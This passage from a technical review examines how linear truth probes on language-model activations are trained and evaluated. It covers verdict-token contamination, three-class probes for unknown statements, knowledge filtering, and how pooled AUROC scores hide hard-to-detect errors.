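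They fitted a mean-difference probe to the final layer's activation just before the verdict. On new questions, it predicted the model's verdict with a median AUROC of 0.996. Then they asked the model whether the proposed answer was *incorrect*, which reverses the meaning of "Yes", and applied the same probe. Its median AUROC for the model's original verdict fell to 0.354, meaning it usually ranked the answers backwards, as it would if it were partly detecting that the model was about to say "Yes".

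They removed this influence as follows:

1. Show the model the same question and answer with different instructions. In some prompts it had to reply "Yes" or "No", in others "True" or "False", a letter, or a short sentence.
2. Subtract the activation under one instruction from the activation under another. The question and answer are the same in both prompts, so the difference should mostly reflect the instruction.
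3. Add differences between positive and negated questions from two other tasks, which were judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether a response is safe.
4. Find the directions that recur across these differences. Jang and colleagues kept as many directions as they could recover consistently from two separate halves of the data, typically eight.
5. Remove the part of the probe that lies along those directions.

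If the columns of $E$ are these directions, with length 1 and at right angles to one another, the corrected probe is

$$w_{\text{isolated}} = (I - EE^\top)\,w$$

Jang and colleagues call its output the isolated judgment. Finding $E$ requires no labels. They found it without using the negated question about correctness or three instructions that reversed the usual meaning of a reply. The table gives the median AUROC for predicting the model's verdict on the ordinary yes/no question.

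| Instruction | Original probe | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary yes/no question | 0.996 | 0.988 |
| Negated question | 0.354 | 0.925 |
| "No" means correct | 0.628 | 0.913 |
| "False" means correct | 0.727 | 0.910 |
| "0" means correct | 0.917 | 0.963 |

The models often contradicted themselves when the question changed. On the exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts under the ordinary and negated questions expressed the same judgment only 29% of the time. The corrected probe still predicted the ordinary verdict from activations on the negated question, with an AUROC of 0.92. Jang and colleagues conclude that the model had kept its judgment but failed to express it.

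Anything that predicts the ordinary verdict and stays the same across prompts could also explain this result, including the model's familiarity with the subject. If a model tends to say "Yes" about subjects it recognises, a probe fitted to its verdicts will partly detect recognition. The subtraction in step 2 can't isolate that part, because both prompts concern the same subject and their familiarity cancels out, so it stays in the corrected probe. The method can remove the effect of how a model expresses a verdict, but the verdict may still be a guess rather than a belief.

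The problem also affects probes with world labels. When Jang and colleagues used the answer key for both training and testing, the probe's average AUROC was 0.815 under the ordinary question and 0.650 under the negated one. Removing the same kind of directions raised the score under the negated question to 0.802. The disruption is larger with verdict labels, which makes sense because those labels match the model's next word in every training example, while the answer key matches it only when the model judges correctly.

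A researcher can avoid much of this by reading the activations at an earlier layer. Halfway through the layers, the probe trained on the answer key had an AUROC of 0.786 under the ordinary question and 0.783 under the negated one, without any correction. If the probe is for given statements, the researcher can more simply collect the verdicts in one run and the activations in another, where the model sees only the statement and has no verdict to prepare. This may lose some of the signal. In the experiments with the answer key, a probe fitted on activations from before the model saw any question about correctness had an AUROC of 0.741, compared with 0.818 for one fitted on activations from just before the verdict.

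### Giving unknown statements a third class

The remaining choice is to keep unknown statements and train the probe to recognise them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad do this with sAwMIL (Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning), which classifies a statement as true, false or neither.

In multiple-instance learning, the training labels belong to groups of items and not to the individual items. Here, the group is a statement and the items are the activations of its tokens. The method assumes that only a few tokens carry the relevant signal and tries to find them. To train a probe that separates true statements from all others, it goes through these steps:

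1. Fit a support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes. Every token in a false or invented statement should score −1 or lower. For a true statement of $n$ tokens, only the average has to reach $(2-n)/n$, which is what it would be if one token scored +1 and the rest −1. For ten tokens this is −0.8.
2. Use this classifier to score every token in the true statements. Give a token a positive label if it is among the highest-scoring ones and belongs to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia." All other tokens get a negative label.
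3. Fit a new support vector machine to these individual tokens.

The same steps produce a probe for false statements and one for statements that are neither. A final regression combines the three scores $g_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad z_k = \alpha_k g_k + \beta_k$$

The method can also abstain, using conformal prediction. For a new statement, it rejects any possible label that fits worse than about 90% of the correct labels in a separate calibration set. If exactly one label remains, the probe outputs it. Otherwise, the probe abstains. For statements similar to the calibration set, the method keeps the correct label at least 90% of the time on average.

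#### The datasets and models

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built three datasets. Each contains both plain and negated statements.

| Dataset | Source of the real facts | True | False | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | GeoNames, a geographical database | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 |
| Medical indications | DrugBank, a database of drugs | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 |
| Word definitions | WordsAPI, a dictionary database | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 |

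A typical invented statement is "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia." The invented names came from a program that learns which short letter sequences follow one another in real names and then generates new names from them. All the names were checked against reference lists, and those for places, drugs and diseases were also checked by web search. Discarding any city name within one or two letters of a real one left 219 of the original 500.

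They tested 16 open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Seven were base models and nine were chat models, including two trained further on biomedical text.

#### Results against binary probes

The comparison included three binary probes trained only on true and false statements. These probes also used conformal prediction, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad counted their abstentions as "neither". They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing.

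When sAwMIL had to classify every statement, it averaged 0.96 for cities, 0.79 for medicine and 0.87 for words on new statements of the kind it was trained on. The mean-difference probe scored 0.60 to 0.80 on cities, depending on the model, and 0.48 to 0.60 on medicine.

The next table shows how well each probe transferred, averaged over the two datasets it was not trained on. One of the binary probes also fits a direction for whether a sentence contains a negation. The three-class support vector machine is a simpler alternative to sAwMIL that trains only on the last token.

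| Probe | Trained on cities | Trained on medicine | Trained on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference, binary | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Binary with a negation direction | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Three-class support vector machine | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| sAwMIL, every statement | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| sAwMIL, excluding abstentions | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The simpler three-class probe achieves most of the improvement when both methods have to classify every statement, so adding the third class seems to matter more than searching for the right token. The search helps when the researcher doesn't know where the claim ends. When the simpler probe classified statements by the highest-scoring token anywhere in the sentence, its transfer scores fell to between 0.24 and 0.40, while sAwMIL's stayed the same.

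The binary probes did badly partly because they rarely abstained on invented statements. For Gemma-2-9B-it, the mean-difference probe classified 79% of the statements about invented cities as true, 19% as false and 2% as neither. For the older Gemma-7B, it classified 4% as true and 79% as false. The probe had not been trained on any invented statements, so whether it classified them as true or false depended on the model. The same could happen after a perfect knowledge filter, because that also leaves the probe with no examples of statements the model does not know.

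The comparison favors the three-class probes because they were trained on names from the same generator that produced the test names. A probe that detects made-up spelling could do well on the third class and even transfer from invented cities to invented drugs. The scores can't show how much of the improvement comes from detecting spelling.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether the directions influence what the models write. They shifted activations along each direction and checked whether the probability of the correct answer changed differently from that of random words. At the stronger setting, it did in 41 of 48 combinations of model and dataset for sAwMIL's truth direction, 24 for the mean-difference direction, and 40 for the binary probe with a negation direction. A probe therefore doesn't need a third class to find a direction with this effect.

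#### What the third class does to the truth direction

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, and they conclude that models don't store truth and falsehood along a single axis. But training each probe against both other classes can produce this result even if there is only one axis. Suppose known truths and falsehoods lie at $+\Delta/2$ and $-\Delta/2$, and unfamiliar statements at a vector $n$ that is perpendicular to $\Delta$ and equally long. With equal classes, subtracting the average of the other two classes from each gives

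$$w_{\text{true}} = 0.75\,\Delta - 0.5\,n, \qquad w_{\text{false}} = -0.75\,\Delta - 0.5\,n$$

The cosine between these directions is −0.38, compared with −1 for exact opposites. Support vector machines don't compute differences of averages, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a "true" direction trained this way can partly mean "familiar". Such a direction is useful for rejecting invented statements, but if it is used alone as a truth probe, it is likely to give lower scores to unfamiliar truths.

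#### Real facts the model doesn't know

The main limitation of sAwMIL is that it uses world labels to train the true and false classes on real statements, although Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that these labels can differ from the model's own. The appendices describe no filter for what each model knows. Cities needed at least 30,000 inhabitants, and the names of drugs and diseases had to appear in a collection of common texts, but these rules were the same for all 16 models. A statement that the model gets wrong therefore keeps a label that contradicts the model's belief, as it does when a binary probe is trained on every statement.

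Real statements that the model does not know are also a problem. The medical dataset labels "PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors" as "true" even if the model has no information about PR-104, but it labels a statement about the invented drug Alostat as "neither". If the model represents the two names in the same way, the labels contradict each other. If it represents them differently, training the probe to recognise Alostat won't teach it to recognise ignorance about PR-104.

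The models' answers suggest that the second possibility occurs at least sometimes. The earlier calculation implied that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct says "true" to 13% of the drug statements it doesn't know, and it also said "true" to 13% of statements about invented drugs. For Gemma-2-9B-it, the calculation gives 66%, but the model said "true" to only 23% of statements about invented drugs. Gemma also answered "neither" for 18% of the invented drug statements but for no more than 1% of the real ones. False beliefs about real drugs could explain part of the difference between 66% and 23%, since the calculation assumes there are none.

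A better third class would include real facts that the model has repeatedly failed to show knowledge of. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also suggest using facts that became known only after the model's training data ended. These involve ordinary names and real events, so a probe couldn't recognise them by their spelling. The researcher could then train the other two classes on facts the model knows, add misbelieved statements labeled with the model's own verdicts if the probe is meant to measure belief, and save the statements with invented names for testing.

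## Comparing probes trained on all facts with probes trained on known facts

In theory, a belief probe trained only on facts the model knows should outperform one trained on all facts. The size of the gain depends on the model and the data, so researchers have to measure it. They can do this directly by training one probe on all the facts and another on only those that pass a knowledge filter, keeping everything else the same.

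### How to run a controlled comparison

A fair comparison uses the same model, layer, type of probe and number of training statements for both probes:

1. Write a true and a false version of each fact. Assign facts to training or test at random, keeping the two versions together.
2. Test whether the model knows each fact, using its answers and not its activations.
3. Put the training facts that the model knows into a filtered training set.
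4. Draw an unfiltered set of the same size at random from all the training facts, with the same number of facts on each topic as the filtered set.
5. Fit one probe to each set with the same settings.
6. Score both probes on all the test facts, and again on only the test facts that the model knows.
7. Repeat with new random splits to see how much the scores vary by chance.

Matching the sizes prevents the filtered set from losing just because it is smaller. It also keeps the regularization equal. Standard software for logistic regression minimizes

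$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \ell_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the penalty for example $i$ and $C$ is a setting that the researcher chooses. Tyagi and Heimersheim, for instance, use $C = 1$. The sum grows with the number of examples, so the same $C$ regularizes a probe more strongly when the training set is small.

The comparison needs both the full and the filtered test sets because a different probe may score higher on each. In the running example, the model knows 70% of statements, has false beliefs about 10% and has no information about 20%, so a perfect belief probe agrees with only 80% of the world labels. A probe trained on all facts might beat it on the full test set by using clues such as the size of the country, and still do worse on the facts the model knows. Using only a filtered test set, as Tyagi and Heimersheim do, would miss any advantage that the probe trained on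 all facts has on unknown facts.

It also helps to repeat the comparison with different amounts of training data. Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions and scatter equally in all of them, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose also that the average believed and disbelieved statements are $6\sigma$ apart, and that true and false unknown statements look the same on average. A mean-difference probe with a well-placed threshold would then have roughly these accuracies on known test statements:

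| Training statements | Trained on a random sample of all facts | Trained on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 99.4% |
| 5,000 | 99.6% | 99.8% |

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the actual numbers will differ. But if random label noise is the only problem, the gap should close as the training sets grow. A gap that remains points to a systematic difference between true and false unknown statements. The test set also has to be large, because the 1.7-point gap in the middle row is only eight or nine statements out of 500.

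The choice of layer can also affect the result. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* applied a truth probe trained on plain text to statements in a chat format. In a Llama model, the probe performed at chance at layers 24 to 30 but worked at deeper layers. The ranking of two training sets could easily change from one layer to another, so researchers should report every layer or choose one using separate data that favors neither set. The change of format also shifted the probe's scores up or down without changing its direction, so AUROC and accuracy are both worth reporting.

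### The nearest published comparisons

No published study appears to have directly compared probes trained on all facts with probes trained only on facts the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe mostly on known questions but didn't test the alternatives.

Several studies come close to this comparison. Simhi and colleagues compared probes trained on a general set of right and wrong answers with probes trained on a particular model's own answers. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) followed this up by changing the mix of errors in the training data. The table ranks these and other comparisons, starting with those that change the least at once.

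| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Dies and colleagues | Model, statements, type of probe | The labels of statements about invented or fictional things |
| Simhi and colleagues, *HACK* | Model, layer, type of probe | The share of errors that the model makes with high certainty |
| Simhi and colleagues, 2024 | Model, type of probe, prompt, test set | The knowledge filter and the source of the answers |
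| *Probing the Geometry of Truth* | Model, layer, type of probe | Topic, difficulty, sentence form and test sample |
| von Klinski and colleagues | Test data, use of linear probes | Nearly everything about the training data, and sometimes which token the probe reads |

The first two results show little change, but neither compares known facts with all facts. Dies and colleagues relabeled invented and fictional statements, and the *HACK* comparison used only facts the model knew. The 2024 experiment comes closest to comparing probes trained on known facts with probes trained on all facts.

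### Generic and model-specific training data

Simhi and colleagues studied probes that judge a model's own answers. They wanted to detect errors on questions that the model can answer correctly, and they used questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

The generic training set pairs each question with its reference answer and a wrong answer. Mistral 7B generated the wrong answers when given the question and the correct answer and asked for an incorrect one. For the question about which planet has a "great red spot", the reference answer was "Jupiter" and the wrong answer was "Saturn". The set was built without checking whether the probed model knew the correct answers.

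For the model-specific set, they kept only the questions the model answered correctly in all six attempts of their knowledge test. They then asked each question again after three examples with wrong answers, such as "Berlin" for the capital of France. The model's correct answers became positive examples, and its mistakes became negative examples.

They put the same kind of misleading examples before the questions in both sets. They sampled up to 1,000 answers of each class, used 70% for training, and fitted a linear support vector machine to the activation at the last token of the answer. The test answers always came from the model-specific data.

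The generic probes always did worse on TriviaQA for Mistral 7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B, though the gap varied with the model and layer. The results on Natural Questions were similar. The pattern also held when the probes used the outputs of the models' attention and feed-forward components, although accuracy was somewhat lower.

It is tempting to credit the knowledge filter, but the two training sets differ in other ways:

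| | Generic set | Model-specific set |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | All, including ones the model doesn't know | Only ones the model knows |
| Right answers | Reference answers | The model's own |
| Wrong answers | Written by Mistral on request | The model's own mistakes |
| Could the question alone predict the label? | No, because each question has both a right and a wrong answer | Yes, if some questions are easier to get wrong |
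| Same source as the test answers? | No | Yes |

The artificial wrong answers are probably a large part of the problem. Gekhman and colleagues point out that the model often assigns low probability to such answers, so a probe can learn to detect likelihood instead of correctness. In the generic set, a probe could also learn to distinguish reference answers from those Mistral made up. Neither distinction helps much when the model generated all the answers itself.

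Simhi and colleagues note that the generic set could have been better suited to probing Mistral because Mistral wrote its wrong answers, but this gave no advantage. This is some evidence against the idea that the generic set's only problem was that a different model wrote its answers. However, a wrong answer that Mistral writes on request may differ from one it gives when asked for the correct answer.

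The fourth row of the table comes from another experiment, in which Simhi and colleagues trained probes on activations from the end of the question, before the model had answered. Probes trained on model-specific data could predict mistakes. The model is evidently more easily misled by examples on some questions than on others, and its activations reflect this. A probe trained on the model's own answers can learn to recognise these questions, which the generic set doesn't identify. Recognising them is useful for predicting errors but isn't the same as detecting truth.

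The match between training and test data also helps the model-specific probe, though perhaps not by much. Simhi and colleagues trained on mistakes caused by misleading examples and tested on mistakes caused by a different prompt, which had typos and described a weak student who only needed to pass a test. Accuracy at the 15th layer was 5% lower on average than when training and test mistakes came from the same prompt. Both training sets contained only known questions and the model's own answers, so this is a rough estimate of how much accuracy drops when training and test mistakes have different causes.

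If unknown facts were the main reason for the generic probes' poor results, the gap should be larger on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA. *HACK* reports that the three models gave no correct answers to 60% to 64% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 29% to 32% for TriviaQA. Simhi and colleagues call the results on the two datasets similar, which is weak evidence that the main reason was something else.

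One more training set would distinguish between the explanations. It would contain the generic set's reference answers and artificial wrong answers, but only for questions whose answers the model knows. Any difference between a probe trained on this set and the generic probe would come from the choice of questions.

### Different errors on known facts

*HACK* reports in a footnote that a probe trained on generic data was again worse at detecting a model's own errors, but gives no figures. Its other experiments are more informative, and one tests whether the division into known and unknown questions is meaningful, which any comparison of this kind depends on.

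Simhi and colleagues subtracted the average activation of wrong answers from that of right ones and added a multiple of the difference while the model was answering. They intervened at the 48 attention heads, small components of the model, whose activations best separated the two groups. This adds no outside information, so it should mainly help when the model already has the fact. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of the errors on unknown ones. They calculated a separate direction for each type of error, so some of the gap could arise because one direction was better than the other. But the gap appeared in all three models and with four kinds of prompt, which suggests that the knowledge test detects a real difference between the two types of error.

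They then looked at errors that models made with high certainty on questions whose answers the models knew. They measured certainty by the probability of the first token, the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens, or how much the meaning varied across repeated answers. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions were made with high certainty, depending on the model, dataset and measure.

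An ordinary probe at the 15th layer detected high-certainty errors better than methods based on prompting or on the model's certainty. When Simhi and colleagues repeated these errors in the training data until they made up 65% of it, the probe improved further and beat existing methods by 1% to 5%.

This gain came without any change in whether the model knew the facts. Two training sets made up entirely of known facts can still produce different probes because they contain different kinds of error. A controlled comparison should therefore use the same number of false statements in both sets and draw them from the same source.

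### Simple facts and exam questions

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that probes trained on simple facts generally did better on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself. This is more surprising because the simple facts had less in common with the test data.

The simple statements covered six topics, including cities, inventors and Spanish translations, and some were negated. The MMLU data had 50 questions from each of 57 subjects, with one right and one wrong answer per question. The MMLU probes were trained on about 4,000 of the resulting 5,700 question-answer pairs. The comparison covered logistic regression, a mean-difference probe, a support vector machine and a small neural network, all applied to Llama-3.1-8B.

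The choice of layer favored the simple facts, which could help explain this result, along with noisy labels and the greater difficulty of exam questions. The researchers chose layer 12 because true and false statements from the simple datasets were furthest apart there, relative to the scatter within each class. A later layer could be best for exam questions, since the model may need more processing to work out an answer. The two scores also come from different sets of questions, because the simple-fact probes were tested on the whole MMLU sample and the MMLU probes only on the remaining 30%.

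Training the MMLU probe on only the questions that the model answers correctly would help separate noisy labels from the other explanations. Haller and colleagues found a higher AUROC on such questions, but their result doesn't separate these explanations because they also filtered the test questions, which could have made the test easier.

Another experiment in the same paper shows a possible cost of training only on simple facts. Llama-3.1-8B answered TriviaQA questions 20 times each, and a support vector machine trained on the simple statements judged the answers. Overall, 55.3% of the answers were right. The probe accepted 80.3% of them, and 64.1% of the accepted answers were right. From these figures, we can work out how it treated each class:

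$$\frac{0.803 \times 0.641}{0.553} = 93\% \text{ of right answers accepted}, \qquad \frac{0.803 \times 0.359}{0.447} = 64\% \text{ of wrong answers accepted}$$

The probe clearly transferred to the new task, but at a threshold of 0.5 it let through almost two thirds of the errors. Its training data probably included few facts that the model didn't know, so it had few examples of guessed answers to learn from. Moving the threshold or training on harder facts might help, but the experiment doesn't show which would work better.

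### Transfer from easy facts to harder ones

Marks and Tegmark provide the best-known example of training a probe on facts that the model very likely knows. Their results show how well such a probe can perform. They didn't train a matching probe on unfiltered facts, so the results can't show that filtering helps.

"The Geometry of Truth" trained probes on statements about cities or comparisons of two numbers, sometimes adding the opposite statements. It tested them on its own simple datasets and on three harder collections from earlier work, with 1,200 claims about companies, 4,450 miscellaneous claims and 31,960 claims that test factual recall. Some of the claims in the harder collections were ambiguous, badly written or controversial. In Llama 2 13B, the direction along which the city statements varied most also separated true from false statements in other datasets, including the harder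 ones. But the paper's main accuracy figures average over easy and hard test sets, so they don't show how much accuracy the probes lost on the hard ones.

Probes on larger models generalised better. This may be partly because larger models know more of the test facts, since nobody filtered the test sets by what each model knew. Marks and Tegmark instead favor the explanation that larger models represent truth more generally. In the 13B model, true statements of the form "x is larger than y" lay in the opposite direction from true statements of the form "x is smaller than y". In the 70B model, true and false statements of both types separated along a common direction. Knowing more facts wouldn't explain this difference, because it concerns how the models represent simple comparisons.

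*Probing the Geometry of Truth* found a similar trend with negation. It trained probes on plain statements about a topic and tested them on the negated versions, which contain the same facts. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B, succeeded on four for Llama 3.1 8B, and succeeded on all six for the 70B model trained to follow instructions. The standard was low, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success. Still, results from comparing filtered and unfiltered training on a small model may not hold for a large one.

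Adding opposite statements to the training data also improved Marks and Tegmark's probes. Negated city statements helped the city probes mainly with negated Spanish translations. The negations added no new facts for the model to know or not know, so sentence variety can improve a probe independently of knowledge.

Marks and Tegmark also shifted activations along each probe's direction and measured how much this changed the model's true-or-false outputs for Spanish translations. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treated false statements as true with the same confidence as it treated true ones. For the mean-difference probe on the 13B model, adding negated city statements to the training data raised the effect from 0.77 to 0.85. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26, although it made the probe more accurate. If the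 purpose is to find a representation that the model uses, a comparison of filtered and unfiltered training should include this kind of test as well as accuracy.

### Explaining a gain from filtering

If a probe trained only on known facts performs better, cleaner labels are only one possible reason. Known facts also tend to be more famous and simpler to state, and filtering can change the mix of topics.

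A researcher can test the effect of label noise by training a probe only on known facts, with some of their labels reversed. In the running example, reversing 20% of the labels at random weakens the mean-difference direction as much as the unknown and misbelieved facts do. If this probe performs as badly as the unfiltered one, random label noise is enough to explain the gain from filtering. If the unfiltered probe performs worse, the facts it was trained on must do some harm beyond adding random label noise.

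A researcher can test whether the gain comes from easier sentences by comparing two models that know about equally many facts. The researcher collects the facts that only the first model knows and the facts that only the second knows, then trains a probe on the first model with each list. Both lists should be about equally obscure, but the first model knows only one of them. If the two probes do equally well on facts the first model knows, the gain from filtering must have come from something other than its knowledge. Models like those of Simhi and colleagues would provide enough data, since each knew about 7,000 to 8,000 of the Natural Questions and any two disagreed on roughly a quarter of those. Some of the disagreements will be errors in the knowledge test, which would make the two probes look more alike than they should.

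*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) warns that probes trained on one or a few datasets may fit accidental features of those datasets. A filter that removes most facts about drugs but keeps most facts about cities makes this more likely. Variety isn't always important, though. Gekhman and colleagues reached similar conclusions whether they trained a separate probe for each of their four question types or a single combined probe.

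Filtering leaves the probe with fewer training examples, which puts it at a disadvantage. This can't explain a gain from filtering, but it could hide one if the researcher doesn't train both probes on the same number of examples. Gekhman and colleagues found that 1,000 training questions worked almost as well as 2,000, so discarding half of a 2,000-question dataset may do very little harm. More data also doesn't make up for unsuitable data. Of the eight probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested, the one with the largest training set, 129,776 responses, still failed at least one of their three tests.

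## Reporting accuracy for known, unknown and misbelieved facts separately

Researchers can also apply a knowledge filter to the test set, which changes the reported score even if the probe stays the same. In the running example, a perfect belief probe agrees with 80% of the world labels. The same probe scores 87.5% if the researcher removes the unknown statements, and 100% if the researcher also removes the misbelieved ones. When the probe judges the model's own answers, removing unknown facts can instead lower the score. A score on "known facts" is therefore hard to interpret without the scores on the facts that the filter removed.

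### How filtering the test set changes the score

On a balanced set of researcher-written statements, a probe that reads only the model's knowledge gets about half of the unknown ones right, so removing them raises its score. This makes scores from unfiltered test sets hard to compare across models. For *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built more than a million true and false statements from a database, with subjects ranging from famous to obscure, and didn't filter them by what each model knew. A probe's AUROC rose from 0.82 on a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.944 on one with 72 billion. Larger models may represent truth more clearly, but they also know more facts. If neither model had false beliefs, the earlier formula would give a perfect belief probe an AUROC of 0.82 if the small model had no information about 60% of the statements, and 0.944 if the large one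 had none about 33%. Separate scores for known and unknown statements would show how much of the improvement comes from knowledge.

When the model writes its own answers, a probe can flag errors on unknown facts just by detecting that the model doesn't recognise the subject. Removing those facts leaves errors about subjects the model does recognise, which are harder to tell from correct answers, so the probe's score can fall.

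The effect can change again if the model only has to choose between two answers. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. The model had to pick the right scientist. They also asked it separately about the deciding fact for each scientist, which let them score the same error detectors on all the questions and on only those where the model knew both facts. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

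| Detector | All questions | Questions where the model knew both facts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on a middle layer | 0.646 | 0.730 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.657 | 0.671 |
| Consistency of repeated answers (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.580 | 0.593 |
| Variation in meaning across repeated answers (semantic entropy) | 0.528 | 0.518 |
| Checker that reads both scientists' profiles | 0.987 | 0.926 |

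Filtering helped most of the detectors that had no outside evidence, but only slightly, probably in part because a model that doesn't know the facts still picks the right scientist about half the time. Knowing the facts may not have prevented many errors either. DeepSeek V3.2, without extended reasoning, was wrong on 34% of the questions for which it knew both facts and 41% of the others. If the Llama model behaved similarly, whether it recognised the scientists would barely predict whether its answer was right. The checker with access to the profiles got worse on the same subset, so the effect of a filter also depends on what the detector reads.

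### The errors that a single AUROC hides

Cheang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that some errors are much harder to detect than others. They asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people listed in Wikidata, a public database. They classed an error as associated if blocking information from the person's name changed the output more than it did for the average correct answer. They measured this change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the block, which is 0 if they are identical and grows as they differ. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 8,787 errors, 1,406 of them associated and 7,381 unassociated.

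Each type of error had its own detectors, trained on 1,000 errors of that type and 1,000 correct answers, and tested on 200 of each. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama.

| What the detector reads | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Activation at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
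| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views alone detect unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87, without access to the model or its answer. A probe that scores around 0.9 on these errors may therefore detect little more than whether the person is well known.

The activations help explain the difference. At layer 25, the last-token activations of unassociated errors still had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. For correct answers and associated errors it was about 0.2, because information about each person had pushed the activations in different directions. The unassociated errors formed a cluster that a probe could separate from correct answers, while the associated errors overlapped with correct answers almost completely. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) similarly found that detectors got worse as misleading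 correlations became stronger.

#### Calculating the pooled score

If one detector compares all the errors with the same correct answers, its overall AUROC is the average of its scores on the two types of error, weighted by how common they are. Taking 0.60 for associated errors and 0.90 for unassociated ones as illustrative values,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1406}{8787} \times 0.60 + \frac{7381}{8787} \times 0.90 = 0.85$$

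The detector's overall score of 0.85 would fall only to 0.84 if the detector did no better than chance on associated errors (an AUROC of 0.50). It would fall to 0.60 if a researcher removed the unassociated errors from the test set. A reader who sees only the 0.85 would think the detector works fairly well.

The 0.85 is only an illustration, because Cheang and colleagues trained a separate detector for each type of error, and a single detector may do worse. When they trained one detector on a mixture of both types, the AUROC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

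The overall score also depends on how popular the people in the questions are. For the people with the fewest page views, 94% of the answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For those with the most, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. Associated errors therefore made up 1% of the errors about obscure people and 29% of the errors about popular people. With the same illustrative values, the detector would have an AUROC of 0.90 for the obscure people and 0.81 for the popular ones.

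Associated errors make up an even larger share of the errors a detector misses. At a threshold of 0.5, the last-token probes caught 87% of unassociated errors and 60% of associated ones. If these rates hold for popular people, more than half of the undetected errors about them are associated. The probe for associated errors also wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers, compared with 7.5% for the probe for unassociated errors.

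#### Why associated errors aren't the same as false beliefs

The two types of error that Cheang and colleagues distinguish only roughly match unknown and misbelieved facts. An associated error may come from a false belief that the model holds consistently, or it may be a slip on a fact that the model usually gets right. An unassociated error usually means that the model lacks the fact, but the model could have stored it and failed to retrieve it. Asking the question several times would help to separate these cases. The experiment also covers only four kinds of fact about people and two fairly small models, so the proportions could be quite different for other facts and models.

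Simhi and colleagues instead used a knowledge test to separate errors on known facts from errors on unknown facts. They then trained a linear classifier on the model's activations to distinguish these two groups and correct answers. It was 60% to 70% accurate when they induced the errors on known facts with misleading examples, and about 50% accurate when they used milder prompts. Guessing would give 33%. The activations evidently contain some information about the type of error, but not enough to sort a test set reliably, so researchers should assign the groups with a test based on the model's answers.

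The groups need different remedies. *When the Wrong Key Wins* recommends using uncertainty and activations to detect errors caused by missing knowledge, and checking the answer against outside evidence for confident errors caused by wrong knowledge.

### When the model can say "I don't know"

Errors on unknown facts aren't always the easiest to detect. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting errors on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They sorted the models' wrong answers by asking each question again with up to 30 rewordings and several instructions and sampling settings. An error counted as recoverable if any attempt produced the right answer. Averaged over all methods, errors that the models never corrected were slightly harder to detect than recoverable ones. Methods that read internal states detected the never-corrected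 errors more easily, which fits the results for probes above.

Another instruction invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Questions that never got a right answer but sometimes got an uncertain one went into a separate group, which reduced the share of never-corrected errors from 36% to 4%. Seven detectors based on uncertainty had missed 34% of these errors under the original grouping, but they missed 50% of those that remained. So when a model answers "I don't know", many of the easy errors drop out of the test set without any filtering, and the errors it still states confidently are harder to catch. Two studies can therefore get different scores from the same detector because only one of them counts "I don't know" as an error.

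These groups don't match known and unknown facts exactly either. When a model consistently gives the same wrong answer to a question, it has a false belief, but that error goes in the never-corrected group along with errors from ignorance. The recoverable group probably contains some lucky guesses. On half of the recoverable questions, Gemma answered correctly for no more than about 17% of the rewordings, and Llama for no more than about 13%.

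### Scoring only the questions on which models differ

A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may be detecting how hard the question is for any model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's own activations predict its success better than another model's do. The researchers used Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. For each model, they recorded which questions it answered correctly, then trained one probe to predict this from its own activations at the end of the question and others to predict it from the activations of different models given the same question.

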